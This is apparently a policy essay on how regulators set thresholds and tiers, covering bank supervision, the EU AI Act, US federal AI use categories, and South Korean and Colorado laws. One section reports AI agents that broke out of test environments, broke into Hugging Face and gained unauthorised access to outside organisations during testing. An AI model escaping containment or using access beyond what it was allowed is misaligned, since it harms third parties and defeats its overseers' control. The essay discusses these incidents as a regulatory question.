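The Federal Reserve, the main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work that April. It had raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018, which delayed that supervision by at least three years. In the meantime, about eight people supervised the company. Their scheduled hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and they rated its management satisfactory every year. A team of 20 took over in 2021, but the stricter rules had long transition periods.

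| | Under the earlier rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision | From $50 billion in assets | From $100 billion |
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2020 | Due in 2024 |
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Required | Not required |

The bank had put most of its customers' deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

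The Federal Reserve first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who hadn't understood how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't made it fix known problems quickly enough. It blamed the changes that followed the 2018 law too, together with a shift in policy that made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

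One of the lost rules, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve calculated that the company would have been about $14 billion short of the full requirement in February 2023. An extra $14 billion would not have covered even the first day's withdrawals, so the rule could have saved the bank only by changing what the bank or its investors did earlier. The bank might have taken fewer risks, or investors might have become worried sooner after seeing the ratios it would have had to publish. The requirement would have applied because the bank's foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion, so the bank might also have avoided it by keeping that exposure lower.

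The Federal Reserve said stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient (Fortune, 2023).

### Could supervisors already see the problem?

Critics of this explanation reply that supervisors didn't need stricter rules to see the danger. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the bank's condition was obvious from the ordinary financial reports it filed with regulators. Anyone who valued its securities at market prices could see by early March, without a stress test or liquidity ratio, that it was probably insolvent. The American Action Forum, a think tank, also disputed the weight the Federal Reserve gave to the 2018 law and put more of the blame on inflation and rising interest rates.

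The Federal Reserve's own records support much of this reply. A special report in June 2022 listed the company among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital, and staff cited it as an example of a bank at risk in a February 2023 briefing to the board (Federal Reserve). Supervisors had issued 54 formal findings against the company since 2019. When it failed, 31 were still open, about three times as many as at similar firms.

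But the size thresholds also affected what supervisors did with this knowledge. They didn't want to seem to be applying large-bank standards to a smaller bank. When the company moved up a tier, it kept its satisfactory ratings, which made the new team slower to downgrade it. Even then, the Federal Reserve placed it in the lowest category of large banks, so it received fewer examination resources.

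A lower threshold would therefore have given supervisors more staff and authority earlier, but little new information. They might still have acted too slowly. The larger team spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before the team delivered it. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that the causes of a single failure are hard to separate.

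The narrower system also led to arguments about definitions. Congress and the Federal Reserve had replaced a fairly simple size threshold with several categories, each with its own tests and transition periods. The bank and its supervisors worked hard to determine which rules applied and when, and the bank regularly hired consultants to prepare for the next category. In this case, an attempt to fit the rules more closely to each bank's risk created the kind of work that critics usually blame on broad tiers.

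### Serious harm from ordinary models

A size threshold missed a dangerous bank that wasn't among the very largest. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) see a similar problem in the AI Act, whose strictest duties for general-purpose models cover only "the most advanced" ones. They argue that a less advanced model can also do widespread damage if enough people and companies use it.

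The problem begins with the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which the Act ties to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider several readings. If a risk had to be of a kind that only the most advanced models pose, hardly any would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If a risk only had to involve something that advanced models can do, such as writing text, large-scale discrimination could qualify. They would prefer a broad definition but conclude that the law most likely covers risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models.

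That reading can leave out the larger harm. Suppose biased advice from chatbots does €40 million of harm a year whether the models are old or new, while help with cyberattacks does €1 million a year with old models and €10 million with the newest. Under that reading, only the cyberattacks would count as a systemic risk, although the bias does four times as much harm.

Hacker and colleagues give the example of image generators that are far from the frontier but can produce fake nude pictures of real people. They also describe how one widely used model could spread the same bias through hiring, lending and content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, avoids part of this problem by applying its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That threshold doesn't depend on how advanced a service is compared with its rivals.

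They accept that legislators may have practical reasons to limit the duties to certain models. A threshold can spare small companies, give everyone a clear rule and let regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. But they object that the Act builds this limit into its definition of the risk, which implies that older models can't cause systemic harm.

Other parts of the AI Act cover some of these harms, so the gap is smaller than it looks from the rules for general-purpose models alone. Hiring and credit scoring are on the high-risk list, and the 2026 amendments banned certain systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. But legislators added that ban two years after they published the Act. The high-risk rules also make each provider assess its own product. If 500 recruitment tools use the same biased model, each provider may find a small problem, but none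 has to assess the effect on an applicant whom all 500 tools mark down.

### Duties that cost little when they reach too far

The case for a wide tier is strongest when the duties are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

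Casper and colleagues argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban could do real damage. They say the same uncertainty is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. If a law requires developers to register any model above a computing threshold, the main downside of setting the threshold too low is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They consider that burden "practically negligible" compared with the possible harm from AI.

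How wide a tier should be depends on how strict its duties are, as the refund program shows. With the original figures, the program's expected harm is €20,000 (20% × €100,000), too little to justify the full duties. Suppose registering it costs the company €300 and takes half an hour of the regulator's time, worth €250. If registration prevents even 5% of the harm, it saves an expected €1,000 at a total cost of €550, so the program should be registered.

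Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. They also argue that companies have a reason not to write down dangers, because an injured person's lawyer could use the documents in court. A duty to keep records removes the option of leaving dangers undocumented. If courts and the public can examine the records, developers also have a reason to manage risks at least as well as their competitors.

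Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 duties are a heavy burden by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. That is a fair reply for frontier developers, but it doesn't help a small company that a wide tier includes by mistake. Process rules can also be expensive. Most of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems concern processes or documents, and a 50-person company could spend more than €200,000 on them in the first year.

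Reports that are easy for companies to file can still take officials a long time to read. American banks and other financial institutions file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, and investigators have to find the useful ones. A register avoids much of this problem if officials can search it without reviewing every entry. It can also show which companies use the software, which New York's hiring law left unclear.

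### Harm before a product is on sale

Even a wide tier can miss harm that happens before a system reaches the market. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing internal testing. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Act's rules for advanced models are meant to address systemic risks including cyberattacks and loss of control, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product is placed on the market or put into service.

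OpenAI's tiers had a similar gap, because most safeguards for High models were conditions for release, and in July the company had not yet rated any model Critical.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports from Euronews that the EU's AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for more information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said that the office's first requests under the Act covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

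Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether it can enforce the Act in these cases. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test.

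An anonymous Commission official agreed that the EU wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the exemption better, because an escape isn't a product launch. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception doesn't much help the Commission because it is about planned trials outside a laboratory. The Commission's stronger argument is that an exemption meant to let researchers experiment makes less sense once an experiment has harmed people who never agreed to take part.

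Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, The News International, 2026). The EU may soon test that view. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

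Lowering the computing threshold wouldn't settle this dispute, because a model can be above the threshold and still be in testing. If Scannell is right, the Act doesn't cover the escape at all, whereas under the Commission's reading, the Commission can act once the agents have done damage outside the company. A possible fine of up to 3% of annual sales might still persuade a developer to build stronger barriers, but under the official's reading the AI Office couldn't enforce the Act against a weak test environment until something had escaped from it.

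## Which tier designs keep scrutiny on the most dangerous systems?

Legislators can change how a tier works as well as how much it covers. They can have regulators screen systems before inspecting them, put heavier duties on some systems than others, or take uses off the tier's list as evidence comes in. Several governments have tried versions of these designs, though few have run long enough to show results.

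### A quick screen before a full inspection

The regulator in the earlier example can inspect 200 systems a year. A narrow tier would cover 1,000 systems, 80 of them dangerous, and a wide tier would cover 3,000, 95 of them dangerous. Suppose the regulator first spends an hour on each system, reading a questionnaire and looking for complaints, and that a full inspection takes 60 hours. Screening the wide tier would then take as long as 50 inspections, leaving time for 150.

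If the screen flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones, it flags 76 dangerous and about 291 harmless systems in the wide tier. The regulator can inspect fewer than half of these and expects to find 31 dangerous ones, five times as many as without a screen. But the same screen flags only 156 systems in the narrow tier, so the regulator can inspect them all and finds about 65 dangerous ones.

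| Dangerous systems found | Narrow tier (1,000) | Wide tier (3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections, no screen | 16 | 6 |
| Screen flags 10% of harmless systems | 65 | 31 |
| Screen flags 2% of harmless systems | 66 | 76 |

The wide tier does better only if the screen flags fewer than about 3.4% of harmless systems. False alarms matter this much because nearly 97% of the systems in the wide tier are harmless. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would reveal 45 more dangerous systems, while keeping it at 10% but flagging every dangerous system would reveal only six more.

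The wide-tier screen also misses 19 dangerous systems, and companies will learn which answers keep inspectors away. Random inspections would do little about either problem. If the regulator used 30 of its 150 inspections on randomly chosen systems that the screen hadn't flagged, it would find six fewer dangerous systems among the flagged ones and have only a 20% chance of finding any among the others. A company that lied to avoid being flagged would face about a 1% chance of inspection. With a fine of €300,000, its expected loss would be about €3,400, too little to deter it if honest answers would lead to €20,000 of compliance work.

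The regulator could use those hours to check questionnaires instead. If comparing a company's answers with its manual and advertising takes three hours, the regulator could do 600 checks in the same time, covering 23% of the unflagged systems. The expected fine for a lie would rise to about €68,000, assuming the check reveals it. These checks wouldn't catch a bias that the company hadn't noticed.

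### Several criteria together

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and that month asked a group of experts for advice on regulating advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group wrote in response, compared four kinds of threshold: the size of the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's results in tests, and its effect on the world, such as how many people use it. The group advised legislators to start from the purpose of the law when choosing a threshold. The threshold in a law against misuse would depend on what a model can do, while the threshold in a law about disruption to society would depend on how widely people use it.

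They then asked how early and how easily each quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. A model's effects, for example, become clear only after release, which is too late to trigger a duty about training data. They cited New York's hiring law as an example of what happens when companies alone decide whether a law covers them. Like Heim and Koessler, they thought computation worked best as a first filter, and they advised legislators not to use it alone. They also wanted regulators to be able to change a measure's threshold or replace the measure altogether.

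How a law combines its criteria matters as much as which criteria it uses. Suppose a law uses three tests whose mistakes are unrelated, and each test catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| A system enters the tier if it meets | Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 73% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 97% | 2.8% |
| At least one | 99.9% | 27% |

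If a regulator could apply all three tests within the hour it spends on screening, it would find about 80 dangerous systems in the wide tier and 78 in the narrow one using the two-out-of-three rule. Real tests tend to misclassify the same systems, so the gain would be smaller. Each extra test also gives a company another result to challenge.

South Korea's AI law counts a model as advanced only if it meets all three of its criteria. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists these as training computation above 10²⁶ FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model anywhere met all three.

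### Rules for companies instead of models

A law can also attach its duties to the developer, as California and New York do in part with their revenue tests. A company-wide rule can cover testing before release, which the AI Act exempts, so it could require secure test environments before an agent escapes from one. It also dilutes scrutiny less, because an inspector can examine a developer's security once instead of once per model.

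Bommasani and colleagues warned against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which AI developers get more scrutiny. DeepSeek was small but built very influential models, and Anthropic and OpenAI also had few staff for companies of their importance. A big retailer that was only experimenting with AI could meet a size threshold. Spending on AI development would be a better measure, though regulators would have to audit it and companies could argue about what counts.

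Company-wide rules are less useful for recruitment software, because one firm may sell both a harmless file converter and a biased ranking tool. They can also encourage box-ticking, because the easiest way for a company to show that it manages risk is to write policies and procedures. The breast implant maker PIP, for example, had a certified quality management system while it was filling implants with unapproved silicone.

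### Different duties inside one tier

A screen can also determine how much each company has to do. In the earlier examples, full compliance costs €20,000, registration costs €300, and the screen flags 10% of harmless systems.

| Design | Dangerous systems under full duties (out of 100) | Cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tier, full duties for all | 80 | €20 million |
| Wide tier, full duties for all | 95 | €60 million |
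| Wide tier, registration for all, full duties if flagged | 76 | €8.2 million |

The graded tier covers almost as many dangerous systems as the narrow one at less than half the cost. It also leaves a record of the 19 it misses, which an inspector can return to after a complaint.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts software that helps federal departments make decisions about people into four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, including how serious and how reversible its effects are, and the score determines the level. Software at the lower two levels can decide without a person, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. A system at the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

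A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions has 15% deducted from its system's score. A system that scored 58% would drop to about 49% and fall from the third level to the second. Departments can therefore lower a system's level by making it safer, which providers can't do under the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter. They can also lower it by describing their precautions generously, since each department scores its own system. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can question the answers, but a score can't show how the software treats people in practice.

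More tiers create more boundaries to argue about, but a company saves less by crossing each one. In the earlier example, a company could avoid €200,000 of compliance costs by rewording its product, at an average cost of €80,000. If the duties rose in four steps of €50,000 each, dropping one step would cost €65,000 on average (€30,000 + 10% × €350,000) and save only €50,000, so the company would comply. It would still save money by avoiding all four steps at once, so the lowest boundary needs the most scrutiny.

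### Scoring each system by scenario

In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues discuss a 2023 draft of the AI Act and propose classifying each system by the circumstances of its use instead of its general field. Their method, which borrows from climate science, considers four factors: the hazard (such as biased data), the rights exposed to it, the vulnerability of the people affected, and the safeguards already in place. An authority would use these to estimate a likelihood and a severity, then look up the risk category in a grid.

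It would then check whether the category's restrictions were proportionate:

Result = (interference × weight of the benefit) / (importance × weight of the right)

"Interference" is how much the restrictions reduce the system's benefit, and "importance" is how much it matters to protect the competing right in this case. Novelli and colleagues suggest keeping the category if the result is between 1 and 4. Their example is software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The benefit is public safety, which has a weight of 4, and the interference is 16. The competing right is to be punished only for what one is guilty of, which has a weight of 4 and an importance of 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so they would keep the category.

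If the importance were 2 instead of 4, the result would be 8 and the authority should reconsider. Since the scale runs 1, 2, 4, 16, a company could reopen its classification by successfully disputing a single step. The grid is also sensitive to small differences, since a moderate harm is limited risk at a likelihood of 39% but high risk at 41%. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might draw that line elsewhere.

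The grid also works badly for rare disasters, because it puts the most severe harms in the limited-risk category whenever their likelihood is below 20%. The water program from the earlier example, with a 0.1% chance of causing €500 million of harm, would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties.

To reduce disputes, Novelli and colleagues would have EU legislators set the main factors and weights, and national authorities do the scoring. That takes the decision away from companies but gives the authorities more work. The regulator in the screening example has 12,000 hours a year for inspections. If each assessment took 24 hours, scoring all 3,000 systems in the wide tier would take 72,000 hours, while scoring only the 367 flagged by a quick screen would take about 8,800. Scenario scoring is therefore more practical as a second step, for systems that a simple rule can't classify.

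### The US government's high-impact category

In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain categories of use are high-impact, but an agency official can rebut this in writing. Agencies had a year to meet minimum requirements for their high-impact uses, including testing and impact assessments, or stop those uses. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

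The previous rules, from 2024, covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 351 such uses in the 2024 inventory, or 16.5% of the total, and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3%. The narrower definition explains only part of the drop in the share. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects, and only one is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

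Of the riskier 2024 uses that Brookings could trace, 85% were still in the top category a year later. Agencies moved eight uses up and 32 down, more than half of the 32 on the grounds that AI wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. The uses that moved down included software for sorting threats at FBI field offices. Agencies also decided that 110 uses OMB presumed to be high-impact were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it is hard to tell whether software is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Asking whether it is part of the process would settle many disputes but put more uses in the top category.

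Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The deadline of 3 April 2026 prompted some agencies to supply more of it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of all high-impact uses, filled in the required fields for 90 uses in operation and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, which may have been right, since these are general office assistants.

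The same report describes only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the Energy Department didn't classify as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because relabelling a use is easier than justifying a waiver with a risk assessment, reporting it to OMB within 30 days and renewing it every year.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory only in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the border agency removed the high-impact label from a tool that confirms travellers' identities, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the risks. The immigration agency moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025. But the department also gave the high-impact label to an airport screening tool, and it retired software that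 scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond, without explaining whether the new requirements were the reason.

Each agency checks its own systems, so a smaller category mainly reduces that agency's work instead of freeing up a shared team of inspectors. This gives officials a reason to remove the label. OMB could make removal harder with little effort by refusing any downgrade without a published reason and requiring agencies to keep the old risk file.

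### South Korea's nearly empty category

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also has a "high-impact" category, for sectors such as energy, transport and finance. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials described it as covering fully automated systems and believed that no domestic service belonged in it yet, though driverless cars might later. A category that small doesn't overload inspectors, but it doesn't protect anyone either. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min criticised the science ministry for choosing not to add uses to the list when it drafted the detailed rules.

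The small category hasn't prevented arguments about definitions. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, every provider has to check in advance whether its product is high-impact and can ask the ministry to decide. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that businesses were still raising concerns about the criteria six months after the law took effect. In November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported a lawyer's complaint that it was unclear who had which duties.

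Penalties can explain little of this, because the government has promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in serious cases, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Companies seem to want to know whether their systems fall in the category even when being wrong would cost them little. The category may also grow. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, one of which would add software that assigns work and manages staff.

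### Colorado's lighter duties

Colorado kept a wide category but cut the duties attached to it. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. They replaced it before it took effect, and the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

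Colorado's new law drops risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies must instead tell people about the software, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer corrections and human review. The law covers software that "materially influences" a decision. It also ends exemptions for some federally regulated businesses, so Consumer Finance Monitor expects it to reach many companies that the old law would not have covered (*Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

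The new law resembles Mendeloff's advice to regulate more hazards less strictly. It saves companies from writing assessments that nobody may read, but it also removes the duty to look for bias before using the software. A rejected applicant can get an explanation of one decision, but that won't show whether the software rejects women more often than men. "Materially influences" is as open to argument as "substantial factor", though the law requires the state to write detailed rules, which could settle some questions for everyone at once.

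### Taking uses off the list

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission remove a use from the high-risk list, and Article 112 requires it to review the list every year. The Commission does not appear to have removed anything so far. It has had little evidence to base a removal on, because providers don't yet have to report serious incidents with high-risk systems.

The conditions also make it easier to add uses than to remove them. The Commission can add a use within the listed areas if that use is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove one only if the use no longer poses any significant risk and removing it wouldn't reduce overall protection. A use that is much safer than the others, but still poses some significant risk, could therefore stay listed indefinitely. Legislators could instead make each entry expire after five years unless the Commission renewed it.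 That would force a decision of the kind the FDA avoided for decades with some old device types. But a dangerous use could drop off the list if the Commission missed the deadline.

Random inspections would help here, because inspections that target suspicious systems make a whole category look more dangerous than it is. In the earlier examples, when compliance cost €20,000, a use belonged in the tier if more than 2% of its systems were dangerous. When compliance cost €216,000, the threshold was 22%. To be 95% confident that the share is below 2%, inspectors would have to examine about 150 randomly chosen systems and find nothing dangerous. To be equally confident that it is below 22%, they would need only 13 systems with the same result. A regulator with 200 inspections a year could run the 13-system test on every doubtful use on the list, but the 150-system test on only one use a year.
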